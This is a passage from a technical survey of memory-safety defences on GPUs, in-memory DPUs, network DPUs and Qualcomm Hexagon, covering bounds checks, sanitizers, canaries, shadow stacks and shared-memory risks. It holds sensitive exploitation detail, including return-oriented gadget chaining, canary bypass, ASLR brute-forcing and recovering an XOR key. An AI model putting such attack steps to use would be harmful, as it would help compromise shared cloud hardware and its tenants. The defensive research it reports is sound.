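Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Let-Me-In*, did away with the table. Their design rounds every buffer up to a power of two, with a minimum of 256 bytes, and starts it at a multiple of its size. A five-bit code E in the pointer is then enough to record the size. For a buffer of S bytes,

E = ⌈max(log₂ 256, log₂ S)⌉ − log₂ 256 + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A 1,000-byte buffer gets E = 10 − 8 + 1 = 3, which stands for 1,024 bytes.

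Buffer A gets 256 bytes, from 10,240 to 10,495. Dividing any of these addresses by 256 and ignoring the remainder gives 40. Index 128 is at address 10,752, which gives 42, so a pointer to it has left the buffer. The hardware makes this comparison whenever the program calculates with a pointer, by checking whether the upper bits of the address have changed. If they have, it sets E to zero, and any later read or write through that pointer fails. Waiting until the program uses the pointer avoids false alarms, because correct loops often move a pointer one step past the end of an array and then stop without using it.

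Let-Me-In requires programs to be recompiled, and it does not yet protect pointers stored in memory. When a program frees a buffer, Let-Me-In invalidates the pointer used to free it, but any earlier copy of that pointer still works.

*Implicit Memory Tagging* (Sullivan, Ibn Ziad and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tag memory without storing the tags. Data-centre GPUs already keep error-correcting bits alongside their data, and the paper assumes 16 such bits for every 32 bytes. The hardware calculates these bits from the data and the tag together, then stores only the data and the bits. When a program reads the data, the hardware repeats the calculation with the tag from the pointer. If that tag is wrong, the result does not match the stored bits.

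The GPU must still correct single flipped bits, so it has to distinguish them from wrong tags. Sixteen check bits provide 2^16 − 1 = 65,535 different error signals. The 256 data bits and 16 check bits need one each, or 272 in total, and a T-bit tag needs another 2^T − 1. A 15-bit tag fits, because 32,767 + 272 is less than 65,535, but a 16-bit tag does not.

Longer tags make accidental matches much rarer. With random tags and two values reserved for other uses, an out-of-bounds access that lands in another buffer goes undetected one time in 14 with four-bit tags and one time in 32,766 with 15-bit tags. A memory allocator can also guarantee that neighbouring buffers have different tags, but this halves the number of values available for each buffer.

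Implicit Memory Tagging doesn't work on GPUs without error correction, including many consumer cards. It can also miss small overflows, since each tag covers 32 bytes. Rowhammer bit flips that coincide with a wrong tag might hide the mismatch, but Sullivan and colleagues left such attacks out of scope.

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the table of bounds but makes it smaller and faster to use. The compiler inserts an instruction that fetches the bounds of each original pointer, usually at the start of the GPU kernel, and every later access must stay within them. If the program fetched the bounds only after a pointer to A had strayed into B, it might get B's bounds and miss the error. A small cache holds recently used bounds, so the full table can use a compact structure that is slower to search.

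GPUArmor leaves stack arrays to software checks or canaries because none of the 28 GPU kernels its designers studied used local memory. That makes sense for performance, but it gives weaker protection to the stack frames that hold return addresses.

The designs have these costs, according to their own papers:

| Design | Average slowdown | Extra memory | Main hardware changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUShield | 0.8% | About 192 KB per GPU kernel | A checking unit and about 900 bytes of cache in each multiprocessor |
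| Let-Me-In | 0.22% | 18.73% | A small circuit in every integer arithmetic unit, and a check on each read and write |
| Implicit Memory Tagging | None | None beyond error correction | New error-correction circuits and wider address connections |
| GPUArmor | 8% | Two words per buffer | Two new instructions and a cache for bounds |

Let-Me-In's extra memory use varies widely around its average. Two benchmarks needed 86% and 93% more memory because each of their buffers was slightly larger than a power of two, and Let-Me-In rounded it up to the next one, almost doubling its size.

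None of the slowdowns was measured on a real chip, and they vary with the programs tested. When Lee and colleagues simulated GPUShield for the Let-Me-In paper, it slowed one benchmark by 42.5% and another by 24%, because threads in these programs access scattered addresses that often miss GPUShield's small cache of bounds. Implicit Memory Tagging's slowdown is given as zero because it adds no memory traffic, but the Let-Me-In paper lists it at 2.69% without explaining the difference. Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues (2025) reported a 2.3% slowdown in a preprint of GPUArmor, but 8% in the journal version. A variant that uses tags and needs no recompilation stayed at 2.2%.

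The designs also differ in what they catch. Lee and colleagues compared Let-Me-In with GPUShield and with cuCatch, a software tool from NVIDIA. They based the comparison on published descriptions:

| Where the out-of-bounds access occurs | Test cases | GPUShield | cuCatch | Let-Me-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global memory | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Device heap | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Local memory | 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
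| Shared memory | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Between fields of one structure | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lee and colleagues were judging their own design against its rivals, but Jaewon Lee also led the work on GPUShield, which does poorly here.

### What is cheaper on a GPU, and what is dearer?

The threads of a warp access memory together, so GPUShield can check all their accesses with one comparison. The threads also tend to use the same few buffers. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 6.5 buffers per benchmark across 145 GPU benchmarks, and no more than 34 in any of them, whereas a CPU program may create millions of separate objects. GPU buffers are also much larger. In one benchmark suite, each covered an average of 1,425 small memory pages, compared with an estimated 6.6 for a standard set of CPU programs. A cache that holds the bounds of only four buffers therefore almost always has the right entry.

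GPUs can also hide some of the delay that checks add, because a multiprocessor runs another warp when one has to wait for memory. In the GPUArmor study, only about 6% of executed instructions accessed global memory, which is low compared with CPUs.

Having many threads can even make weak tags more reliable. cuCatch gives each thread's stack frame a random three-bit tag, to detect a pointer that a program still uses after its function has returned. The tag catches the error in a single thread with a probability of 7/8. If n threads make the same mistake, the chance that at least one check catches it is

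1 − (1/8)^n

For a full warp of 32 threads, this is almost certain.

Storing extra information is a bigger problem on a GPU than on a CPU, because memory is scarce and thousands of threads compete for it. Some CPU designs double the size of each pointer to store its bounds. GPU threads keep their pointers in registers, so doing the same there would leave room for fewer threads. cuCatch adds four bytes of information to every 32 bytes of memory, or 12.5%, which could take up to 10 GB on an 80 GB card. GPUArmor needs only about 19 KB for the 1,184 buffers in the busiest program its designers studied.

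Objects that belong to individual threads are harder to protect. If every thread allocates its own memory on the device, there can be thousands of buffers, and threads in the same warp may have buffers of different sizes, so GPUShield's single check for the whole warp no longer works. When the GPU shares an address space with a newer CPU that uses 57-bit addresses, a pointer also has only seven spare bits, enough for 128 buffer IDs. Three of the 28 GPU kernels in the GPUArmor study had more than 1,000 buffers.

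The slowdown depends most on where the check runs. Let-Me-In's hardware checks slowed programs by 0.22%. Lee and colleagues also tested Baggy Bounds, an older CPU technique based on the same power-of-two rule, by adding its checks to GPU code as ordinary instructions, which slowed programs by 87%. When they used NVBit to insert Let-Me-In's checks into compiled SASS, programs took 73 times as long.

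### Checking programs on today's GPUs

NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, like NVBit, inserts its checks into compiled machine code, so it can test closed-source libraries. However, programs took 33 times as long to run with it on average in the Let-Me-In study, and 72 times as long with its predecessor in the GPUShield study.

Singh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench*, measured how many kinds of memory error a defence catches, using 149 small CUDA programs with one deliberate error each. One program fills a 32-byte buffer, keeps writing into the buffer next to it, and then checks whether a known value there has changed. On unprotected GPUs, 134 of the 149 programs produced a visible effect, such as corrupted or leaked data.

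The researchers ran Compute Sanitizer's memory checker on 144 tests, leaving out five that involve data races. It caught 18:

| Type of error | Tests | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| From one global-memory buffer into another | 30 | 10 |
| Within or between a thread's stack frames | 24 | 0 |
| From one shared-memory array into another | 20 | 0 |
| From one constant-memory object into another | 4 | 0 |
| From one kind of memory into another | 12 | 0 |
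| Between fields of one object | 14 | 0 |
| Past the end of all local or shared memory | 4 | 4 |
| Using memory after its lifetime, or freeing it wrongly | 36 | 4 |

The results were the same on three GPUs from the Ampere and Hopper generations. The checker uses guard zones, so it accepts any address that belongs to a live buffer, even if the pointer was meant for a different buffer. On the stack, it detected an overflow only when the access left the thread's local memory, so it missed the kind of overflow that Guo and colleagues used to overwrite a return address.

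It did better with memory that GPU kernels allocate for themselves, where it caught every overflow that ran straight from one buffer into the next. CUDA places a small header in front of each of these buffers, and the headers may act as guard zones. Another of Compute Sanitizer's checks found all four reads of uninitialised memory, and a third found 10 of the 11 cases in which a program freed memory wrongly.

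Compute Sanitizer's score of 18 out of 144 shows that a clean report from it is weak evidence that a program has no memory errors. The score does not estimate how many real bugs it finds, because Singh and colleagues chose the tests to cover many kinds of error, including some that may be rare.

cuCatch is much faster and checks actual bounds. Ibn Ziad and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, built it into modified versions of the company's compiler and driver, and measured an average slowdown of 19%. On the more demanding programs in the later GPUArmor study, the slowdown was nearly 36%. cuCatch needs a program's PTX, so it cannot add checks to a library that NVIDIA supplies only as SASS. It also treats each stack frame as a single object, which means that it misses overflows between arrays in the same frame.

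CuSafe, by Lu and colleagues, is open source and runs on unmodified NVIDIA GPUs. It combines tags in pointers with bounds stored next to each buffer, which adds only 0.3% to memory use. It slowed 44 programs, including large language models, by an average of 13%, and LLaMA 3 8B by less than 15%. In a test of 33 programs, CuSafe detected more kinds of error than the other tools, but the programs came from its own developers. Singh and colleagues ran only Compute Sanitizer on GMSBench, a larger set, so CuSafe has no comparable score on it.

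### Errors that need the right input

A tool that checks a running program can find only the errors that occur during that run. *Chasing Elusive Memory Bugs in GPU Programs* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a fluid simulation. The user's settings determine the size of an array, but the host always launches 256 threads per block. If the user sets two of the inputs to 1, the array has only 24 elements, but the threads still read up to index 255. A test with larger inputs would not reveal the error.

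The SCuBA tool examines source code without running it. It works out how the host calculates the size of each buffer and how each thread calculates its index, then uses a solver to check whether any input could push the index past the end. It also tracks cases where a programmer has divided one buffer into several arrays, which ordinary bounds checks treat as a single object. In 20 programs, SCuBA found 45 errors that Compute Sanitizer missed, with no false alarms.

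This kind of analysis needs both the host and device source code, so outsiders cannot use it on closed libraries. Automatically generated inputs, as in the cuFuzz tests by Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, can also trigger hidden errors in such code. Input-dependent errors are less of a problem for a check that runs in production, because it is active when an attacker sends the harmful input.

### Testing tools and production defences

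Compute Sanitizer slows programs too much to be used outside testing. cuCatch might be fast enough for some services, but its designers built it for debugging and assumed that nobody would try to get around it. An attacker could, for example, try to store an out-of-bounds pointer in memory so that the program later fetches the wrong buffer's bounds for it.

CuSafe is the most plausible candidate for production use on existing GPUs. An operator might accept a 13% slowdown for a service that handles images from strangers, but less readily for a large language model that already needs expensive hardware. However, Lu and colleagues present CuSafe as a sanitizer, a tool for finding bugs. A published test against an attacker who knows how it works would greatly strengthen the case for using it in production.

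Oracle included memory tags in its SPARC CPUs, and AmpereOne server CPUs support Arm's version. No GPU maker appears to offer an equivalent for production use. In addition to Compute Sanitizer, NVIDIA offers a compiler option that keeps the stack pointer within the thread's stack, but the option does not check individual arrays.

NVIDIA researchers designed Implicit Memory Tagging and GPUArmor, so the company has at least two detailed proposals to choose from. The version of GPUArmor that needs no recompilation would be especially useful because it could also protect closed libraries and programs that exist only as SASS.

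## Which of these defences exist on DPUs and other ML accelerators?

NVIDIA's GPUs have canaries and some address randomisation. UPMEM's in-memory DPU, a small processor inside a memory chip, has neither, and it also lacks W^X and CFI. Network DPUs such as NVIDIA's BlueField have general-purpose cores that run Linux and can use its defences. They also have packet-processing cores, for which NVIDIA documents separation between processes but no canaries or ASLR. Qualcomm's Hexagon, a signal processor that also runs machine learning on phones, can scramble return addresses in hardware, but only after software has set a key.

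### Hijacking a processor inside memory

The host copies code and data to each UPMEM processor, starts the processor and copies the results back. The code is written in ordinary C. Each processor has 24 KB of memory for instructions, 64 KB of working memory for the stack and current data, and a 64 MB bank of main memory. It can run up to 24 threads at once.

*PIMROP* (Tegge, Fang and Jones, Syracuse University, November 2026) describes what seems to be the first ROP attack on a commercial processor of this kind. The researchers wrote a function that copies a request from main memory into a 32-byte stack buffer without checking the request's length. They ran it on UPMEM's simulator and sent it a 128-byte request, which overwrote the saved return address. The function then returned into a routine that copied a secret to memory the host could read. In another attack, they copied the secret by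 chaining gadgets from the runtime library, so the program didn't need to contain such a routine. Each attack worked in all 10 runs.

The researchers consider a cloud service in which one customer's request determines how much data a DPU copies, while the same DPU holds another customer's secret. The attacker has to know which runtime library the program contains, but not the program's own code. UPMEM publishes the library, so anyone can study it in advance.

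The library contains 517 gadgets in 6,711 instructions. They cover the five kinds of operation that general computation needs, which are loading a constant, reading memory, writing memory, arithmetic and control flow. The researchers also built chains that used a value computed at run time to choose a branch or set the number of loop iterations. They did not build a tool to convert arbitrary programs into chains. All 13 benchmark programs they scanned contained gadgets in addition to those in the library.

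The total is hard to compare with the 278 ordinary gadgets that Roels and colleagues found in CUDA's runtime library. UPMEM's library has only 317 instructions that can end a gadget, so the scan must have counted several gadgets for some of them.

Without ASLR, the code and the stack are at the same addresses in every run, and one prepared request worked every time. Adding ASLR would help less than on a CPU because the instruction memory holds only 4,096 instructions. Shifting all the code together would give at most 4,096 layouts, or 12 bits of randomness. At 100 attempts per second, an attacker could try every layout in 41 seconds.

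The lack of W^X may matter less here than on a GPU. The processor fetches its instructions from a separate memory, so it probably cannot run code directly from a buffer on the stack. But the engine that copies data between memories can also write to the instruction memory, and *PIMROP* recommends a W^X rule for that memory. The researchers assumed that the attacker could not change code, so they did not test whether a hijacked program could overwrite its own instructions.

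### Why canaries fail on the in-memory DPU

UPMEM's compiler is based on LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit, and accepts LLVM's usual canary option. It inserts the checks, but UPMEM's runtime library lacks both the canary value and the function that a failed check calls, so the linker cannot produce a finished program. When the researchers supplied the missing parts, the program ran, but the attack still leaked the secret in all 10 runs and the canary check never failed.

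The canary was on the wrong side of the buffer:

| Position in the frame | Typical CPU | UPMEM's DPU |
|---|---|---|
| Highest addresses | Return address | Return address |
| Middle | Canary | Buffer |
| Lowest addresses | Buffer | Canary |

UPMEM's stack grows towards higher addresses, unlike an x86 CPU's. A function saves its return address above its buffer, but the compiler puts the canary below the buffer. An overflow runs upwards from the buffer and overwrites the return address without changing the canary.

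The researchers compiled the function in 144 ways, combining six optimisation levels, six buffer sizes from 32 to 1,024 bytes, two ways of handling the frame pointer, and one or four threads. The canary was at the bottom of the frame in every version. The fault is therefore in how UPMEM adapted the compiler to its chip, and should be fixed there.

To find out how well a repaired compiler would work, the researchers put the buffer and a canary in one C structure, which forced the canary to sit directly above the buffer. They removed the routine that had copied the secret in the first attack and used only gadgets. The table shows their results, along with those for the compiler's own canary:

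| Position of the canary | What the attacker's input does | Secret leaked | Canary check failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canary | Overwrites the return address | 10 of 10 | Not applicable |
| Below the buffer | Overwrites the return address | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Above the buffer | Overwrites the canary with the wrong value | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Above the buffer | Puts the correct value back | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

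A control test used the same input as the last row but with the wrong canary value. The check detected the attack in all 10 runs, which confirms that the earlier attack succeeded only because the attacker knew the value.

The researchers had compiled the canary's value into the program as a constant, which made it easy to learn. They did this because the DPU gives programs no source of random numbers. The host has one, however, and could send a new value at every launch. An attacker would then need about 4.3 billion attempts on average to guess the four-byte canary, or about 500 days at 100 attempts per second.

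The random value would still need protection. NVIDIA's GPUs keep the original canary in read-only memory, but on UPMEM's chip it would be in the working memory, at a known address, where all 24 threads can read and change it. An attacker who could read that address would know the canary, and one who could write to it could choose the canary's value.

### Length checks that disappear

A length check stops this attack before the overflow happens by limiting each copy to the size of the destination buffer. When the researchers added one, the attack failed in all 10 runs, and all 10 harmless requests still completed normally.

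A programmer has to add this check to each copy by hand, so the researchers also tried an automatic version. C compilers on Linux have a similar feature, \_FORTIFY\_SOURCE, which replaces risky copying functions with versions that check the length. If the compiler can't determine the size of the destination, the program makes the copy without a check.

The automatic version protected the test function, which has a fixed 32-byte buffer, but none of the 12 benchmark kernels the researchers tried. Each kernel compiled to the same number of instructions with or without the feature, and the compiler did not warn that the checks were missing.

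These programs reserve their buffers with UPMEM's standard function for reserving memory, which returns an address but never a size the compiler can use. Buffer sizes can also be unknown to the compiler on a CPU, but there it knows many of them. A developer could switch the feature on, see that the program still worked, and wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

UPMEM could change the memory function to return the size along with the address, or programmers could declare buffers as arrays of fixed size. Either change would add very little overhead, because the check added only two instructions to the test function. Of the 48 copies into working memory in the full set of 16 benchmarks, only six have a length that the program sets at run time. Protecting all six would add 12 instructions.

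These checks cover only copies between the two memories. An ordinary assignment with a wrong array index could still overwrite a return address.

### A shadow stack in hardware

A shadow stack keeps copies of return addresses, so it would catch an altered address regardless of what changed it. *PIMROP* proposes a small shadow stack for each thread, in storage that programs cannot write to. Because an attacker could not alter the copies, the copies would not need a secret key like WarpGuard's.

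The design has room for 24 nested calls in each of the 24 threads and would take up less than 0.03 square millimetres of the chip. The researchers estimate that it would slow a typical benchmark by less than 8%, because calls and returns make up about 8% of the instructions in the median program and the check would add at most one clock cycle to each return.

That estimate comes from counting instructions in the compiled programs, because the simulator does not model time. The researchers regard it as an upper limit, but a program that calls a tiny function millions of times in a loop executes far more returns than its code contains, so its slowdown could be larger. Doing the same checks in software would increase the typical program's code by about 40%, a large increase when the instruction memory is only 24 KB.

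Texas Instruments' commercial C29x processors already have a comparable design. The company's *Protected Call Stack* (2024) describes a hardware stack for function calls and returns that user code cannot access. UPMEM would also need a check for jumps through function pointers, which a shadow stack does not cover.

### How exposed are real UPMEM programs?

The researchers deliberately added the bug used in these experiments, and they found no similar bug when they searched real programs. None of the 48 copies into working memory in the 16 benchmarks allows the overflow that the attack needs, because 42 have a fixed length and the other six limit the length before copying.

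The benchmarks come from researchers who measure performance, so they are weak evidence of how commercial programs would handle hostile requests. They show that careful programmers can avoid the bug with existing tools, but a single mistake is dangerous because the chip has no second line of defence.

The experiments also ran in a simulator rather than on a physical chip. The simulator executes the same instructions as the hardware, so the canary's position should be the same on a real module, but timing and the behaviour of many DPUs running at once could differ. The researchers have not yet tested whether one thread on a DPU can attack another, although all 24 threads share the same working memory.

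### The Linux half of a network DPU

The general-purpose cores of a network DPU look much like a small server. *TurboRetry* (2026) describes NVIDIA's BlueField-3 as having 16 Arm cores and a separate accelerator for processing packets. The Arm cores run their own operating system, which is Ubuntu Linux in *SkimROOT* (2025). AMD's Pensando and Intel's IPU also have Arm cores, according to *Communication Offloading on SmartNIC DPUs* (2026).

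Programs on these cores can use the canaries, ASLR and non-executable data that Linux provides on other Arm computers. Whether they do depends on how NVIDIA and each developer built the software. An earlier card, the BlueField-2, ran a customised version of Ubuntu, according to *Performance Characteristics of the BlueField-2 SmartNIC* (2021). An operator should therefore check the settings on the card itself. Linux's support for Intel's shadow stacks does not help on Arm cores.

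Operators can also choose how much the card and its server trust each other. In one mode, the card behaves like a separate computer with its own network address. In another, all the server's traffic passes through the Arm cores, which can filter or change it. The BlueField-2 has a restricted version of the second mode that places extra limits on the server for security. This helps when a cloud company rents out the whole server but wants to keep control of the network rules.

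### Packet-processing cores

BlueField-3's packet accelerator is a group of small cores with their own memory and operating system. Programmers write its code in C, so buffer overflows are possible. The compiler treats the accelerator in NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card as the same hardware, so its protections are relevant to network cards as well as DPUs.

NVIDIA's *DPA Subsystem* describes a design in which each process has its own address space, and a small operating system enforces the boundaries using the hardware's privilege levels and address translation. A hijacked program should therefore be unable to read another's memory, which is much better isolation than UPMEM's single shared working memory provides. A timer also prevents one program from monopolising a core.

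The cores also restrict what a program can reach outside its own memory. According to NVIDIA's *DPA Development*, a program on the accelerator can access host or GPU memory only through a "window" that its host process has created. It can send packets only through queues that the same process created, and only for the network functions it has permission to use. Some abilities, such as imitating another hardware device, require extra permissions that the developer must build into the program.

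These rules limit the damage from a hijack but don't prevent one. Suppose a packet handler has a window onto a buffer in host memory, and a malformed packet triggers an overflow that lets an attacker take over the handler. The attacker could then change the buffer, because the handler is allowed to write to it. A sensible developer would therefore keep each window as small as possible and treat anything the handler writes as untrusted.

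The stack is 8,184 bytes long and has no documented protection. NVIDIA makes programmers responsible for staying within this limit and warns that programs that exceed it will cause "anomalous behavior", which suggests that the hardware does not reliably stop them.

NVIDIA's *DOCA DPACC Compiler*, the guide to the compiler for these cores, mentions neither canaries nor ASLR. The compiler is based on Clang and accepts ordinary Clang options, which might include the one for canaries. But canary checks also need a canary value and a function to call on failure, and the accelerator's very partial C library may lack them. Linking would then fail, as it did on UPMEM's chip. Even if the program linked, a developer would have to confirm that the canary was between the buffer and the return address, and that its value was random.

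The evidence on W^X is indirect. In slides for the 2026 summit of DPDK, a project for fast packet processing, Kozlyuk (2026) noted that NVIDIA's programming kit has no way to add executable code to a running process. Packet filters that arrive at run time must therefore be interpreted rather than compiled to machine code. This removes one ordinary way to create new code, but it does not show that the hardware prevents data from being executed. The same slides indicate that the cores use RISC-V, an open instruction set whose standard page tables have separate write and execute bits. These cores may therefore have the hardware for W^X, unlike NVIDIA's GPUs, but this needs a direct test.

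### Tenants who share a card

Cloud companies may want to run several customers' packet-processing functions on one card. As on a shared GPU, canaries do not help against a hostile customer, so the card has to keep the functions apart. Zhou, Wilkening and colleagues (2024), in *SmartNIC Security Isolation in the Cloud with S-NIC*, examined how three products did this:

| Card | How a customer's function reaches memory | Protection from other customers |
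|---|---|---|
| Marvell LiquidIO, without an operating system | With full privileges, through direct physical addresses | None |
| Marvell LiquidIO, with Linux | As a Linux process, which may also get direct physical access | Ordinary process isolation, if the operator withholds direct access |
| Netronome Agilio | Through direct physical addresses, without page tables | None |
| Mellanox BlueField | Through a hardware split between "normal" and "secure" memory | The best of the three products |

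Zhou and colleagues demonstrated the weakness on a LiquidIO card, where a malicious function on one core corrupted the packets of an address-translation function on another. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) lists two more attacks from the same research, one that stole the rules of a packet-inspection program and one that blocked the card's internal data bus. Page tables can prevent direct theft and corruption, but they cannot stop one function from using up the bandwidth another needs.

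NVIDIA's BlueField uses Arm's TrustZone to split memory into normal and secure regions. Code in the normal region cannot read the secure region, where a customer can put the sensitive part of a function. But the secure region's own operating system can read everything, so a customer has no protection if that system is malicious or an attacker takes it over. Functions can also learn about each other through side channels such as competition for the memory bus. The BlueField in this comparison had only Arm cores, so its good rating does not cover the packet-processing cores of BlueField-3.

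S-NIC, a research design, gives each function its own cores, memory, cache space and share of the data bus. Even the card's operating system cannot read a function's memory. In simulations, this reduced throughput by less than 1.7%, but it increased the chip's area by up to 8.89% and its power use by up to 11.45%. The slowdown is small partly because each function keeps its share of the hardware, though some of that hardware sits idle when the function has no work.

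### Flaws in the card's own firmware

Isolation between customers depends on the maker's firmware, and NVIDIA's has had serious memory errors. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-23350* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's entry of 1 July 2026 in the public catalogue of security flaws. It describes an out-of-bounds write in the interface through which a server sends commands to BlueField and ConnectX cards. An attacker might use the flaw to run code on the card. *CVE-2025-23351* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a second flaw in identical terms.

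An attacker needs access to a "virtual function", one of several virtual network cards that a physical card can provide. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54608* (2026), cloud operators assign these to customers' virtual machines and containers. Any customer with one could therefore meet the main condition for the attack. Both flaws have a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, partly because the damage can extend beyond the faulty component. For example, a hijacked card could interfere with other customers' traffic.

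A third flaw, which also scored 9.0, affected BlueField-3's software for presenting virtual network cards to a server. Cyber Security News' *NVIDIA BlueField Vulnerability Enables Code Execution Attacks* describes it as a "write-what-where" error, which lets the attacker choose both the address and the value to write. Such a write can bypass a canary, though ASLR and W^X would make the flaw harder to exploit. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) dates updates for these product lines to 28 July.

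Older flaws were harder to reach. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes another out-of-bounds write, this time in the management interface. Its severity score was 6.7 because the attacker already needed high privileges. CVE-2025-23256 was caused by faulty authentication, according to heise online's *Nvidia security vulnerabilities*. Memory defences would not have helped against it, because an attacker with local access to the management interface could change the card's configuration without corrupting memory.

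These entries describe the effect of each flaw but not the firmware's defences. NVIDIA considered code execution possible in the three most serious cases, so any defences present did not rule out a takeover. Operators' only practical response is to install the updates, since they cannot add canaries to the maker's firmware.

### Scrambled return addresses on Hexagon

Qualcomm's Hexagon began as a digital signal processor, a chip for work such as decoding audio. According to Hex-Rays' *Hexagon support*, it now appears in the modem, audio, sensor and computing parts of Snapdragon phone chips, and in their neural processing unit (NPU), the part that runs machine learning. Its functions use a conventional call stack, so an overflow can reach a saved return address, much as on a CPU.

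*Software stack*, a chapter of Qualcomm's manual for version 79 of the Hexagon processor, describes two hardware defences for that stack. In one, a register holds the lowest address that the stack may use, and the processor raises an error if a new frame would go below it. This check applies to applications and the guest operating system, but not to the most privileged mode. It also does not catch an overflow within the stack, such as one that runs from a buffer into the return address above it. BlueField's packet-processing cores have no such documented check.

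For that case, Hexagon can scramble return addresses. When a function starts, the processor combines its return address with a secret 32-bit key and stores the result on the stack. It uses the XOR operation, which changes each bit of the address where the key has a 1. Applying the same key again restores the address. With four-bit numbers:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Function starts | Return address 0101, key 0011 | The processor stores 0110 |
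| Normal return | Stored value 0110, key 0011 | The function returns to 0101 |
| Return after an overflow that wrote 1001 | Stored value 1001, key 0011 | The function returns to 1010, not 1001 |

An attacker who does not know the key cannot choose where the function will return. The scrambling also protects against a write that lands directly on the return address, which a canary would miss. The instructions that create and remove stack frames do the scrambling, so functions need no separate check.

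But the processor never checks the result. It jumps to the wrong address and will probably crash, whereas a failed canary check stops the program before it jumps. An attacker who can read one scrambled return address, and knows the real one from a copy of the program, can also XOR the two to get the key. In the example, 0110 and 0101 give 0011. WarpGuard's tokens do not reveal their key this way.

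If the key stayed the same after a crash, an attacker could also guess a stored address byte by byte, as with CUDA's canaries, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Qualcomm says the key changes regularly and differs between devices, but does not say how often it changes. Each hardware thread has its own key register, so software can give threads different keys.

The key is zero after a reset, and XOR with zero changes nothing, so the defence is off unless the system software sets another value. The manual shows that every version 79 chip can scramble return addresses, but it does not show whether any particular phone does so.

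W^X and ASLR likewise depend on the system software. Qualcomm's *Introduction*, from the same manual, describes a single 32-bit address space for code and data, with virtual memory to protect them. A 32-bit space leaves little room for randomisation, as on 32-bit x86.

Hexagon, Qualcomm's signal processor, also separates programs from its operating system. Check Point Research describes three levels of access. An ordinary program can access only its own memory, a guest operating system can also access the memory of the programs it manages, and the kernel can access everything. Code without an approved signature can run only in a restricted version of the ordinary program level, with limited access to drivers. This lets apps use the processor for general computing without giving them control of it.

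Outsiders struggle to check how well these protections work. Zero Day Engineering (2025), a security research firm, found no software debugger for Hexagon cores in phones. The available hardware debugger is expensive, needs a level of support from Qualcomm that the firm considered impossible to get, and does not work on phones as sold. A study like Guo and colleagues' work on NVIDIA's page tables would be much harder on Hexagon, so a lack of published failures is weak evidence that its defences hold.

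### Google's TPU and Huawei's Ascend

Results from Hexagon don't show whether Google's TPU or Huawei's Ascend has these defences, because those chips have different processors and compilers. A compiler generates most of the code on these chips by translating a neural network into operations on large blocks of numbers. Programmers can also write their own functions, using a tool called Pallas for the TPU and Ascend C, a language based on C++, for Huawei's chips. Indexing mistakes are more likely in handwritten code.

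Such a mistake could lead to a hijack only if the compiled program still contains returns or indirect jumps. Code for a TPU or Ascend chip might have none, like most of the GPU artifacts in Santos-Grueiro's survey, but finding out would require a similar survey of each chip. Bounds checks and separation between customers would be useful either way.

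## What happens to the CPU's defences when the GPU shares its memory?

An attacker who hijacks a GPU kernel used to be largely confined to the GPU's own memory. Since 2023, NVIDIA's Linux driver has let a GPU kernel read and write almost all the memory of the host process that launched it, and this feature is on by default. In *GHost in the Shell*, Roh, Choi and colleagues used this access to learn the host's randomised layout without guessing and then take control of the host process. Host canaries and W^X give little protection against this attack. The researchers also built a defence that slowed a test program by about 1%, but NVIDIA does not appear to have adopted it.

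### From separate memories to a shared one

In the original CUDA model, the host copies data to the GPU and back, and a GPU kernel cannot use a pointer to ordinary host memory. In 2013, NVIDIA introduced Unified Memory, which lets a program request a buffer that both the CPU and GPU can use. The driver moves the buffer's contents to whichever processor needs them, and the GPU still cannot access the rest of the host's memory.

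Heterogeneous memory management (HMM) makes the special request unnecessary. NVIDIA's *Simplifying GPU Application Development with Heterogeneous Memory Management* explains that GPU threads can directly use any memory the program gets from the operating system. This includes CPU threads' stacks, global variables, memory-mapped files and third-party libraries' data.

| Memory model | How the host shares data | Ordinary host memory that a GPU kernel can reach |
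|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | Copies it to the GPU and back | None |
| Unified Memory (2013) | Puts it in a buffer requested from CUDA | None outside the shared buffers |
| HMM (2023) | Passes a pointer to it | Almost all of the host process's memory |

HMM relies on page faults. Suppose a GPU kernel reads a variable on the host's stack:

1. The GPU's page table has no entry for that address, so the GPU raises a fault.
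2. The driver checks whether the host process has a page there.
3. If it does, the driver moves the page to GPU memory and adds it to the GPU's page table.
4. The GPU kernel continues as if the data had always been there.

The driver rejects the GPU's access if the host process has no memory mapped at that address, but it does not check whether the program meant to share the page. HMM can therefore also hide ordinary bugs. A stray pointer that would once have stopped the GPU kernel with a fault may now reach a valid host page, and the program continues with the wrong data.

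Sharing memory is very convenient for large, old programs. NVIDIA gives the example of m-AIA, a physics simulator with almost 300,000 lines of code, whose developers used HMM to work with libraries not designed for GPUs. The company told programmers they need not worry about "accidentally exposing system allocated memory to a CUDA kernel". That advice is reasonable for avoiding crashes in a correct program, but it doesn't address what an attacker could do with the exposed memory.

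### Which computers have HMM switched on?

NVIDIA's r530 driver already contained an early version of HMM in March 2023. It was off by default, and a comment in the driver's code, reproduced in threedots.ovh's *HMM in CUDA on the NVIDIA r530 drivers* (2023), described it as still in development. Later that year, NVIDIA made HMM automatic on computers with all of the following:

- CUDA 12.2 or later, with the open-source version of the r535 driver or a newer one
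- Linux 6.1.24 or later in the 6.1 series, 6.2.11 or later in the 6.2 series, or any version from 6.3
- a GPU from the Turing generation or later
- a 64-bit x86 CPU

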